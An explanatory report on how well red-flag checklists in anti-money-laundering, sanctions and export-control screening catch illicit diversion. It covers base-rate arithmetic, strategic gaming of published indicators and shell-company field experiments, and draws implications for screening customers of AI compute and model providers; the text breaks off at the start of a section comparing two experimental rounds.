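# How well red-flag checklists detect illicit diversion, and what that predicts for monitoring AI misuse

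## What red-flag checklists are and how screening works

A red flag, or indicator, is an observable fact about a customer or transaction that investigators think is more common among offenders than among everyone else. Governments publish checklists of these facts, and banks, exporters and payment firms train staff and program software to look for them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a checklist for exporters called *Red Flag Indicators*. One entry covers goods that make little sense for the customer, such as "sophisticated computers for a small bakery." Few bakeries need such computers, so the bakery may be buying them for someone who could not order them openly. That would be diversion, which means moving goods, money or access from a declared, permitted user or use to a forbidden one.

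A seller who receives that order does not have to refuse it. BIS sets out the steps in guidance attached to the Export Administration Regulations, using the example of a bakery that orders lasers instead of computers. The seller has to ask what the goods are for, who will use them and in which country they will end up, and weigh the answers with everything else it knows. If the answers explain the order, for example because the baker's daughter runs a software firm from the same address, the sale can go ahead. If they don't, the seller should either drop the sale or submit all the information to BIS, for instance as a license application, and wait.

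This duty to inquire begins only when a flag appears. Without one, an exporter has no obligation to "go behind" the customer's word unless an express rule applies. This rule alone would reward sellers for failing to notice flags, so BIS also tells exporters, "Do not self-blind." A company that tells its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use gains no protection, and BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor. One employee's knowledge can also count as the firm's.

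Most of these checklists come from anti-money-laundering, sanctions, and export control law. Compute vendors (companies that sell AI chips or servers, or rent out computing power) and model providers (companies that offer access to AI models they run) now screen customers for similar reasons.

### Anti-money-laundering rules

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act assigns this work to banks, casinos, money-transfer businesses, securities brokers, insurers and several other kinds of financial firm. Each must run a compliance program, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects their reports. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a program includes internal policies and controls (including risk assessment and, where applicable, ongoing checks on customers), independent testing, a compliance officer based in the United States, and staff training.

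The fact sheet accompanies an April 2026 proposal to judge programs by their effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance." If a bank had set up a program to the new standard, FinCEN would generally act against it only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). The change of emphasis matters because an examiner can easily establish that a bank has a software rule for every published red flag, but may learn very little from that about how many launderers the bank catches.

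Banks look for suspicious conduct because there is no official list of money launderers to check customers against. The legal test is loose. Under the federal rule *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) within 30 days of detecting the facts, or within 60 if it has not identified a suspect. It may not tell the customer that a SAR exists, and the law protects it from being sued for filing one. It may still ask the customer about the purpose of a payment or the source of funds, as regulators restated in September 2026.

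*Appendix F* of the examiners' manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of US bank regulators, lists well over a hundred official indicators. Some clearly suggest wrongdoing, such as a customer who tries to persuade a bank employee not to file a required report. Others would fit many honest people, such as "A customer's home or business telephone is disconnected" or, for the bank's own staff, "Employee is reluctant to take a vacation." One entry would also cover the bakery, since it describes businesses whose purchases "do not match the customer's stated line of business." FFIEC cautions that a red flag is "not by itself evidence of criminal activity" and may only warrant a closer look.

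Structuring, the splitting of transactions to stay below a reporting threshold, most clearly shows how much a single flag can establish. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and deliberately breaking up a sum to avoid that report is illegal. The FFIEC list therefore includes cash deposits and withdrawals just below reporting thresholds. But FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, tells banks that they need not file a SAR just because transactions are at or near $10,000. They must also have reason to suspect that the customer intends to evade the report. Software cannot distinguish a shop that deposits its takings of about $9,500 every Friday from a criminal who deposits the same amount, because the transaction data do not show the purpose.

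### Sanctions

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) designates people, companies and governments by name as "blocked," and Americans and American firms may not deal in their property. This prohibition applies well beyond banks. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *OFAC Issues Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion*, describes an enforcement campaign aimed at private equity and venture capital firms, real estate companies, lawyers and businesses that set up trusts and companies for others.

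A bank or payment firm compares the names in its customer files and payment messages with OFAC's list. Once staff confirm a match, they have little left to decide, because the firm must freeze the property and report it to OFAC within ten business days. The prohibition also covers companies in which blocked persons together own half or more, even if those companies are not on any list. This Fifty Percent Rule gives firms a fairly mechanical test, provided they can find out who the owners are.

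OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) deals with blocked persons who move property into other people's names "on paper only" and keep their interest in it. Its red flags, as summarized in Fenwick's *OFAC Issues Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), include "commercially unreasonable transfers," "transfers to family members or close associates" and "unduly complex corporate structures." A firm that sees one should investigate further. Davis Polk, another law firm, argues that the guidance erodes the "bright line" that the Fifty Percent Rule drew between owning a company and controlling it. That seems right as a description of the work involved, because deciding whether a sale to a brother-in-law was genuine takes more judgment than adding up shareholdings, and two careful compliance officers could disagree about it.

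### Export controls on dual-use goods

Dual-use goods, such as lasers, machine tools and chips, have both civilian and military or weapons uses. The exporter does most of the screening of these goods. It checks whether the item needs a license for its destination, whether any party is on a restricted list, and whether anything about the order suggests a false end use or end user. The best-known restricted list is BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organizations subject to special license requirements.

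BIS's official list of red flags for that last question has 29 entries. The older ones are general, such as "Routine installation, training or maintenance services are declined by the customer" and "A freight forwarding firm is listed as the product's final destination." More recent entries are narrower and mostly concern semiconductors. One describes a distributor with no factory that orders chip-making equipment, which suppliers ordinarily customize for the plant that will use it. Another describes a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List. BIS issued a separate set of red flags for AI chips in May 2025.

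An unresolved flag puts the seller at legal risk because many of the prohibitions apply to anyone who knows of a forbidden use or user, and the regulations define "knowledge" broadly. Under the definition that BIS applies, it includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence." BIS may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. Suppose the seller asks the baker about the computers, gets an evasive answer and ships anyway. BIS would not need to show that anyone told the seller where the machines were going, because the odd order, the evasive answer and the decision to ship are together evidence that the seller was aware of a high probability of diversion. According to the official guidance, a firm that proceeds despite an unexplained flag may turn out to have had "knowledge."

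Some flags come closer to settling the matter than others. In October 2024 BIS told financial institutions that four of them may be enough to constitute knowledge, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Calibrating the Crosshairs* (2024), a guide by a compliance-training firm. They are:

- a customer's refusal to give details of end users, end uses or ownership;
- a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list;
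- a party that shares premises with a listed one, or uses an address BIS has marked as high-risk;
- a last-minute rerouting of a payment away from a country of concern.

Banks can be liable because General Prohibition 10 of the regulations forbids financing a transaction with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

The phrase "high probability" has been in the definition of "knowledge" since 1996, as the lawyer Michael Huneke points out in Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls 'Loopholes' Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024). His main example is a $5.8 million settlement in August 2024 over drone-related goods that were not on the Commerce Control List, where BIS relied on the high-probability standard. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) had proposed a different test, "more likely than not," judged by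 what a reasonable person would conclude. The current definition still uses "high probability" and doesn't specify a number.

Most odd orders are innocent, so it is hard to see how one odd fact could show a high probability of crime. The guidance avoids this problem by making the seller ask the buyer for an explanation. A flag counts against the seller only after the buyer has failed to explain it satisfactorily or the seller has chosen not to ask, and it is then much stronger evidence than it was alone.

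### Names and patterns

"Screening" thus covers two tools, and the BIS web checklist includes both. Its first entry, a customer or address similar to one on the list of denied persons, requires list matching. The rest are behavioral indicators, from which the seller must infer that something is wrong.

In list matching, software compares names and addresses with an official list, either exactly or approximately ("fuzzy" matching, which allows for misspellings and different transliterations). The false hits are mostly people who share a name with a listed party, and a reviewer with a date of birth or passport number can usually clear them. Behavioral indicators can flag someone whom no government has yet named, but the reviewer often lacks the evidence to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. A money-laundering specialist quoted in Matthew Redhead's *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (2021),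 a study based on 63 interviews, said that "launderers don't leave a calling card," whereas a bank can confirm or discount a sanctions hit and a fraud victim will ring up.

The Institute for Financial Integrity advises banks to treat name matches and red flags separately. Name matches go to automated screening, while a flag such as a refusal to give details goes to the staff who deal with the client. For every other indicator, the bank should ask how distinctive it is and whether the bank has the data to detect it. The guide's example is a BIS indicator for payments for defense or dual-use products by companies founded after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and based outside the coalition of countries that coordinate export controls. A bank knows when and where its clients incorporated but generally not what a wire transfer paid for, so the search returns every young company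 in a large part of the world, very few of which are buying weapons parts.

The guide would still keep the indicator for later, when an analyst is already examining one client and can find out what the client buys. The indicator is far more useful then, because other evidence has already narrowed the pool of clients. Exporters, by contrast, see the goods and the delivery address but little of the money.

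### One case from account opening to the police

Large banks follow much the same steps, illustrated here with an invented customer, a bakery. When the bakery opens an account, the bank carries out know-your-customer (KYC) checks. It establishes who the customer is, who owns it and what it does, and records the activity to expect. The bank also runs the owner's name through list matching and finds no match.

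Some months later, $60,000 arrives from three senders the bakery has never dealt with, and the next day most of it leaves for an electronics distributor abroad. The bank's transaction monitoring software checks these payments by applying rules to customers' activity over time. According to Redhead, the data usually arrive in daily, weekly or monthly batches, so the money has normally gone before any rule runs. The rules flag unusual use of bank services, unusual deposits, withdrawals and transfers, and links to high-risk places or customers. Banks add minimum amounts and set different thresholds for different groups of customers. Some systems also compare a customer's activity with its own history or with that of similar businesses. The bakery's payments match a rule for money that passes rapidly through an account, so the system raises an alert for someone to review.

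At a large bank, up to three levels of staff can review an alert. The first level, often new graduates in offshore offices, removes the obvious mistakes. A former investigator told Redhead that this job was "like drinking from a fire hose." The second level looks for grounds for concern and may put questions to the client or another bank. At the third, experienced investigators, many with a police or intelligence background, consult wider sources and then close the case, send the customer for a fresh KYC review, or recommend a SAR. Analysts at any level can close the alert, and US banks don't have to document a decision not to file, so some of the best evidence of what a screen misses may never exist.

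If the bank does file, the SAR goes to FinCEN, where investigators can use it. The bank may hear nothing more. Redhead found that authorities in most places give little feedback on reports, so banks set their thresholds from past data and professional judgment, which one specialist called "a shot in the dark." If the three senders bank elsewhere, each institution also sees only part of the activity, which may look harmless on its own. When a bank is under pressure from its regulator, its investigators lean toward filing, because missing a case is worse for the bank than reporting an innocent customer.

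The other two regimes have fewer steps. In sanctions screening, the firm freezes the assets once a match is confirmed. In export control, the exporter responds to a flag by asking questions, then ships the goods, refuses the order or applies for a license.

### Measuring a screen

Four quantities describe how well red-flag screening works, and people often confuse them. For example, a hypothetical firm might screen 100,000 customers, 100 of whom are illicit.

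| | Illicit | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 | 999 |
| **Not flagged** | 20 | 98,901 |

The base rate is the share of screened cases that are illicit, here 100 of 100,000 (0.1%). The detection rate is the share of illicit cases that the screen flags, 80 of 100 (80%). The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, 999 of 99,900 (1%). The false alert share is the share of alerts raised on innocent cases, 999 of 1,079 (about 93%).

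Bankers and software vendors often say that transaction monitoring has a "false positive rate" of 90–95%, but they mean the false alert share. Redhead, who puts the range at about 70–95%, gives the industry's definition as the proportion of alerts that investigators judge to be neither unusual nor suspicious. An actual false positive rate of 95% would mean flagging about 95,000 of the innocent customers in the table, and no bank could operate that way. The firm in the table wrongly flags 1% of innocent customers, yet 93% of its alerts are false because innocent customers are so numerous.

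The industry figure also doesn't measure how many offenders a screen catches. A much weaker screen that caught 8 of the 100 offenders and flagged 100 innocent customers would have the same false alert share of 93%. The figure counts an alert as false when an analyst closes it, even if no one has established that the customer is innocent. Some of those closed alerts will have been correct, and some of the SARs will concern people who did nothing wrong. To fill in the bottom row of the table, a bank would have to know about the offenders its rules never flagged, which it can't learn from its own alerts.

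## What theory predicts about searching for rare offenders

A bank cannot see the offenders its rules miss, but it can assume a detection rate and a false positive rate and calculate what follows. The results depend heavily on how rare offenders are.

### The share of alerts that are true

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Flagged offenders make up a fraction b × d of everyone screened, and flagged innocent people make up a fraction (1 − b) × f. So:

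share of alerts that are true = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a payment firm has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are offenders. Its screen flags 90% of the offenders and 1% of the innocent customers. That gives 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of the alerts concern an offender. The same arithmetic applies to a model provider that scans millions of accounts for a few malicious ones.

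Catching more offenders hardly changes this. If the firm caught all 100, the share of true alerts would rise only to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate matters far more:

| False positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

For half the alerts to be true, the screen could flag only one innocent customer in about 11,000.

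The alerts are still useful, because a flagged customer has about a 1 in 112 chance of being an offender, compared with 1 in 10,000 for any customer before screening. If reviewers then apply an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the software's, 81 offenders and about 100 innocent customers remain, so 45% of the cases are now real. Layered review can therefore work well, provided that the reviewers look at evidence the software did not use.

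Computer security has the same problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small network with a couple of dozen users, whose machines log about 100,000 events a day, two of which are break-ins. Even software that catches both break-ins would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms would be real.

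Axelsson also considered how operators would react to false alarms. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most people stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms are false. The 90–95% false alert share that bankers quote is far above that level. Bank analysts are less free to ignore alerts, since reviewing them is their job, but they can still review each one quickly and expect to close it.

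Rare things can still be fairly easy to find if they look different from what surrounds them. *Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* contrasts a needle in a box of black granules, which is fairly easy to find, with a bamboo knitting needle in a stack of bamboo shoots, which is not. A sanctioned person whose passport number is on an official list resembles the needle in the granules, while a launderer whose deposits look like a shop's takings is closer to the bamboo needle.

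### Adding indicators together

A customer who shows several of a checklist's indicators is more suspicious than a customer who shows one. How much each indicator adds to the suspicion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is its frequency among offenders divided by its frequency among innocent people. When an indicator appears, Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds that the customer is an offender by this ratio. In the payment firm's case the odds start at 1 to 9,999. The screen's ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90, so an alert raises the odds to 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111.

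Four weaker indicators could replace the screen, each present in 50% of offenders and 5% of innocent customers, which gives each a likelihood ratio of 10. If they are independent, meaning that within each group a customer who shows one is no more likely to show another, the ratios multiply. A customer who shows all four has a combined ratio of 10,000, which brings the odds that the customer is an offender to about even.

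So weak signs can add up to strong evidence, but few offenders will show all of them. Requiring all four signs would flag about six of the 100 offenders and about six innocent customers. Requiring at least one would flag 94 offenders and about 185,000 innocent customers. Firms choose a threshold between these two.

Real indicators are rarely independent. A company with no website is also likely to have a residential address, a recent registration and little trading history, because all of these are normal for a new small business. Suppose that half of the innocent companies with a residential address also lack a website, and that 60% of the illicit ones do. For a company already flagged for its address, the missing website then multiplies the odds by 60/50, or 1.2, instead of 10. A compliance officer who treats the two flags as independent would multiply the odds by 100, when the correct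 figure is 12.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated how severe this effect can be for numerical estimates with correlated errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where all sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, n sources are worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, ten sources are worth about three independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than four. Yes-or-no red flags don't follow this formula exactly, but similarly, in a checklist with over a hundred entries, another entry about the same underlying fact adds very little evidence.

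Even an accurate score can lead to wasted effort if checkers use it badly. Schneier on Security's *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (2010) quotes a mathematical result that, in secondary security screening, picking people in proportion to their probability of guilt is no more efficient than picking at random. Suppose one offender is among 1,000 people, ten of them together account for half the probability, and the checker keeps no record of earlier checks. Picking at random takes 1,000 checks on average. Picking in proportion to probability also takes 1,000, because the same ten people are checked repeatedly and half the time none of them is guilty. Picking in proportion to the square root of the probability cuts the average to about 600. Keeping a record of earlier checks removes most of the problem, so a bank that records why it cleared the shop with the $9,500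 Friday deposits need not clear it again every month.

### Crying wolf

Banks also decide which suspicions to pass on to the government, and the penalties they face affect that decision. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built the first formal model of money laundering enforcement to study this. The model follows a single transaction:

1. The transaction is either laundering or legitimate. The bank and the government know how common laundering is, but not which kind of transaction this is.
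2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a high or a low signal of suspicion, which is right more often than not.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, at a small cost. The report cannot convey how suspicious the bank was.
4. The government sees only whether a report exists and decides how hard to investigate. More effort gives it a better chance of learning the truth.
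5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

For example, suppose 1% of 10,000 transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank gets a high signal on 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and on 990 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. If it reports only these, 8.3% of the reported transactions are laundering, compared with 1% of all transactions, so the reports narrow the government's search.

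The other 8,920 transactions include ten cases of laundering, or one in 892. Suppose that a report costs the bank $100 and that the government would prove 1% of the laundering that goes unreported. Not reporting one of these transactions then costs the bank, on average, the fine × 1% × 1/892. Once the fine passes about $8.9 million, reporting is cheaper, so the bank reports all 10,000 transactions, and its reports no longer help the government tell which ones involve laundering.

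Fines can also be too low, so that the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. As fines rise, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started, a pattern Takáts calls the "Information Laffer curve" by analogy with tax rates and revenue. Very high fines leave society worse off than no fines, since banks have also spent money on monitoring and paperwork. Surprisingly, fines on banks should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder and a bank that doesn't report already runs a greater risk of being caught.

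Takáts suggests that regulators could lower fines, or guarantee banks with good reporting records a period without them. They could also charge a fee for each report, so that a bank pays something for diluting everyone else's reports, and return the money to the industry as a whole.

Takáts's US data fit the model loosely. Annual growth in suspicious activity reports from depository institutions roughly doubled, from about 20,000 additional reports a year in 1997–2000 to about 45,000 in 2001–2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But FinCEN levied its first fines for neglected reports only in 2002, after prosecutions had begun to fall, although other laundering fines had been rising since 1996. Prosecutors who moved to terrorism cases after September 2001 would also have brought fewer laundering cases, whatever the banks did.

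The assumption about uninformative reports is probably the weakest. A real SAR includes a written account, so a bank can show which cases it considers serious, and investigators can search and sort reports by computer. That makes complete dilution unlikely, but partial dilution remains plausible. In 2022, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues still treated it as a crucial flaw that anti-money-laundering rules have to fix.

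In Italy, however, on-site inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used Bank of Italy data to compare reporting before and after inspections. The result need not contradict Takáts, whose model predicts that pressure improves reporting until fines pass the upper limit, since Italian banks may have been below that limit.

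Banks can also have reasons to report too little. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models banks that pool what they learn about risky accounts. Every bank benefits from better detection, but each pays its own compliance costs and may lose customers it flags, so each has an incentive to understate risk and rely on the others. In simulations on synthetic data, compulsory sharing achieved 56% of the best possible social benefit, compared with 54% with no sharing and 87% under a scheme that paid banks for accurate reports, judged against later confirmed outcomes. Whether banks over-report or under-report thus depends on who bears the costs of missed and flagged cases.

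### When offenders can read the list

In Takáts's model, launderers make no choices and the share of transactions that are laundering is fixed. Real offenders can read a published checklist and change the behavior it flags. For example, launderers who knew about the $10,000 reporting threshold for cash split their deposits into smaller ones.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game. It opens with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to choose pupils, parents could fill an attic with cheap unread ones, and the number would stop predicting how well pupils do. In the game, one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The other player knows the rule and, before being judged, changes its own features whenever the change costs less than acceptance is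 worth.

Some signs that an AI chip buyer is honest are easy to fake, and others are hard. A diverter can build a website in a day and state a purpose in a sentence, but a working data center costs a great deal of money, and nobody can quickly produce years of genuine trading history. Suppose that before a red-flag checklist is published, 50% of diverters and 5% of honest buyers lack a website, which gives the flag a likelihood ratio of 10. After publication, almost every diverter builds a website, and only 4% still lack one. The ratio falls to 0.8, so a missing website is now slightly more common among honest buyers than among diverters.

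Hardt and colleagues proved that, under a broad class of assumptions about how hard features are to change, the best rule ignores whatever people can change without effort and sets a minimum on what is hard to change. That minimum is higher than it would otherwise be, because people just below it will make the effort to reach it. They tested the approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, where removing a malware link defeats the purpose of the spammer's message. With even a small amount of gaming, their method was more accurate than a standard classifier.

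Honest customers may also lack costly signs. A new cloud company, for example, has no trading history. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that any rule that does better against gaming than the ordinary best rule also puts a heavier burden on the people it judges. The burden is lightest when the sign is something a genuine customer needs anyway. A real cloud company must have somewhere to put its servers, so it can easily answer questions about the building.

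An institution could instead keep the list secret, but Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy fragile, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from who is accepted. Checking claims is another way to make an easily faked sign useful. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models an institution that both scores applicants and audits what they say. Applicants compare the expected costs of their options, and the expected cost of faking is the cost of the fake plus the probability of being caught multiplied by what the applicant would lose.

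In their example, a loan applicant can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate personal assets at a cost of 0.2, and getting caught costs another 2. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, it rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. Self-reported assets are therefore useful to a lender only if it checks often enough.

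A smuggler usually has no honest way to get the goods, so they must either fake legitimacy or give up. They will look for the cheapest way to fake it, which may cost much less than the obvious one. For example, someone who can't build a data center might rent a few racks for the day of the inspection or buy an old company with a clean history. A vendor should therefore judge a sign of legitimacy by the least it would cost to fake convincingly.

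Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also warn against checking as much as possible. Audits lead to false accusations against some honest people, so the best amount of auditing in their model is just enough to deter faking. Applicants respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, so an institution that isn't harmed by false accusations will prefer rare checks with harsh penalties. More frequent checks with milder penalties would be better for society.

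### Deterrence, cost and records

Defenders of checklists can object that counting true and false alerts leaves out most of the benefit. Some offenders never apply because they expect questions. Others pay more to get past the checks, and the paperwork may help convict someone years later.

The arithmetic takes the base rate as given, whereas deterrence would lower it. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, modelled people who pretend to belong to a group, such as a minor with a fake driver's license, and an official who can pay to investigate them. Investigating is worthwhile only if the share of impostors among those who claim membership exceeds a threshold:

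threshold = cost of an investigation / (loss from a missed impostor × chance that an investigation catches one)

If an investigation costs $1,000, a missed impostor costs $1 million and investigations catch half of them, checking breaks even when 0.2% of the people the official sees are impostors. When impostors are more common than this, the official checks more often and fewer people attempt it, and the reverse happens when they are rarer. The share therefore settles at 0.2%, unless the best policy is to check always or never. This means a moderately accurate check can keep impostors rare even when they have a lot to gain.

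This makes a low share of true alerts hard to interpret. Nearly all of a checklist's alerts could be false because it deters most launderers and leaves few to find, or because it hardly works. Fearon's model also shows that a seller's own stake matters. If a missed diverter costs the seller only $50,000, the threshold rises to 4%, so the seller will tolerate 20 times as many diverters. This is an argument for penalties, which conflicts with Takáts's case for smaller ones. The two arguments are easier to reconcile if regulators punish firms for failing to check and are more lenient with firms that checked and missed something.

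Checks can also raise offenders' costs without catching anyone. If passing requires a real office, audited accounts and a plausible director, which together cost $200,000, smuggling schemes that would earn less than that are no longer worth attempting. If anti-money-laundering checks have this effect, they should raise the fees that launderers charge, which Takáts, citing earlier estimates, puts at 5–15% of the sum laundered. *Money Laundering* (2006), a review of the global system, concluded that the system's effects on laundering prices and on offenders' willingness to commit crimes were unknown, apart from anecdotes. The available data weakly suggested that it had not done much to suppress crime.

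The argument from records has better support, since the same review found that the system does help investigations. The odds calculation shows how an alert that is nearly useless for finding an offender can be strong evidence once detectives suspect that person for other reasons. After an alert on a random customer of the payment firm, the chance of guilt is below 1%. But if a tip has already led detectives to put a customer's chance of guilt at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, an old alert with a likelihood ratio of 90 raises the odds to 90 to 9, or a 91% chance, provided the alert doesn't rest on the same facts as the tip.

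Over-reporting also does less harm when investigators search reports by name than when they read them in order of arrival. The harm falls on the 9,999 innocent customers whose records stay on file. For an exporter, the most useful record may be the buyer's written answer about who will use the goods. A smuggler can easily lie in that answer, but if the goods turn up elsewhere, prosecutors can use the signed statement as evidence.

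## Field experiments and undercover purchases

Researchers can measure directly what a screen misses by posing as offenders. They approach a bank, a company-formation firm or a seller of controlled goods, present warning signs they have chosen, and record the response. These studies test real staff who believe the business is real, whereas laboratory comparisons of scoring methods use old records that are already labeled.

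The largest experiments of this kind concern shell companies, which do no business but can hold bank accounts and property. Most have lawful uses, but criminals who can buy one without proving who they are can move money through it almost untraceably. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, expects countries to be able to identify a company's beneficial owner, the person who really controls it. At the time of the first experiment, almost no company registry recorded that person, so countries relied on the firms that form and sell companies to identify them. FATF also expects these firms to take a "risk-based approach," checking riskier customers more thoroughly.

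### Global Shell Games

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman report sending more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Each came from one of 21 invented consultants, who wanted a shell company to limit liability, cut taxes and keep things confidential. The consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm required.

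The researchers randomly assigned each firm a version of the email. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from one of eight small, rich countries with little corruption. In the corruption version, he came from West Africa or Central Asia and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism-financing version, he was a citizen of one of four countries associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Other versions added a sentence about the rules, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

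A firm that followed the international standard would have asked for a certified copy of a photo ID. Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a brief for the research network EGAP, gives the share of emails that led to each response. The researchers ran a separate experiment on US firms, and its figures add up to slightly less than 100%.

| Email version | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified ID | Wanted uncertified ID | Wanted no ID |
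|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International sample** | | | | | |
| Low risk | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism financing | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Extra payment offered | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |
| **US sample** | | | | | |
| Low risk | 72.6% | 12.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 11.1% |
| Corruption | 78.2% | 9.8% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
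| Terrorism financing | 82.2% | 9.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

Of all the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. In the international sample, the corruption profile barely changed the share of firms that offered a company without any identification. The terrorism profile reduced that share, though some firms were still willing. One told a customer with that profile, who seemed to want anonymity, "We can do that for an extra $25."

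The silence is harder to interpret. A firm may ignore an email because it looks suspicious, because nobody reads the inbox or because the firm never serves foreigners. Findley and colleagues wrote again to the silent firms with a bland question about whether they were still in business, and the vast majority ignored that too, so most of the silence was not a judgment about risk. Because the study assigned the emails at random, the firms that received the terrorism email did not differ systematically from those that received the low-risk one, so the profile must account for the extra 13 points of silence.

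That allows a rough estimate of how well the firms screened. Suppose that the 45% of firms that ignored the low-risk customer never answer anyone. Of the other 55 in every 100, 11 refused the low-risk customer, a false positive rate of 20%. About 23 refused or did not reply to the terrorism-profile customer, a detection rate of 42%. The likelihood ratio is about 2 for the terrorism profile and about 1.5 for the corruption profile. An alert from the hypothetical payment firm in the previous section had a ratio of 90.

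Firms that replied demanded certified documents about equally often from both customers, 33% of the time from the corruption-profile customer and 34% from the low-risk one. Findley and colleagues stress that firms were less likely to demand these documents from the corruption-profile customer. The share of emails that led to such a demand did fall, from 18.9% to 15.2%, but nearly all of that fall occurred because fewer firms replied. The results support a milder conclusion than theirs, that the warning signs made no difference to the checks. This is still a failure, because the rules call for stricter checks when those signs are present.

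Criminals can also try more than one firm. The researchers' "Dodgy Shopping Count" is the average number of firms a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. Outside the United States it was 11.5 for the low-risk customer, 11.3 for the corruption profile and 18.5 for the terrorism profile. If firms answer independently, someone with the terrorism profile could email 50 of them in an afternoon and have about a 94% chance of at least one such offer, even though only about one approach in 18 would succeed.

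The firms' location mattered more than the customer's profile. To find a firm that required no identification, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens, compared with about 12 in developing countries and 10 in rich OECD countries. US firms did especially badly. Of those that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample, and only 10 of 1,722 asked for certified documents. Firms had near-perfect records in several countries that license and inspect them, and the United States did neither at the time. The researchers did not assign regulation at random, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of profiles, but it suggests that firms can reliably carry out a simple identity check when someone audits them.

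Emails that cited the FATF standard or mentioned legal penalties did not make firms more compliant. The one exception was in the United States, where mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, reduced the share of firms that asked for no identification from 11.1% to 7.6%. When emails offered to pay extra for confidentiality, fewer firms demanded certified documents, as the table shows, but fewer firms asked for no identification, too. Some firms may have taken the offer as a warning sign.

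### The same test ten years later

Governments tightened their laws on company ownership between the first round of emails, in 2010–11, and the second, in 2020–21. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. It also compares firms' behavior with the financial secrecy and anti-money-laundering laws of 61 jurisdictions, using a database that covers 1990 to 2015 and shows a burst of reform on beneficial ownership in 2012–13.

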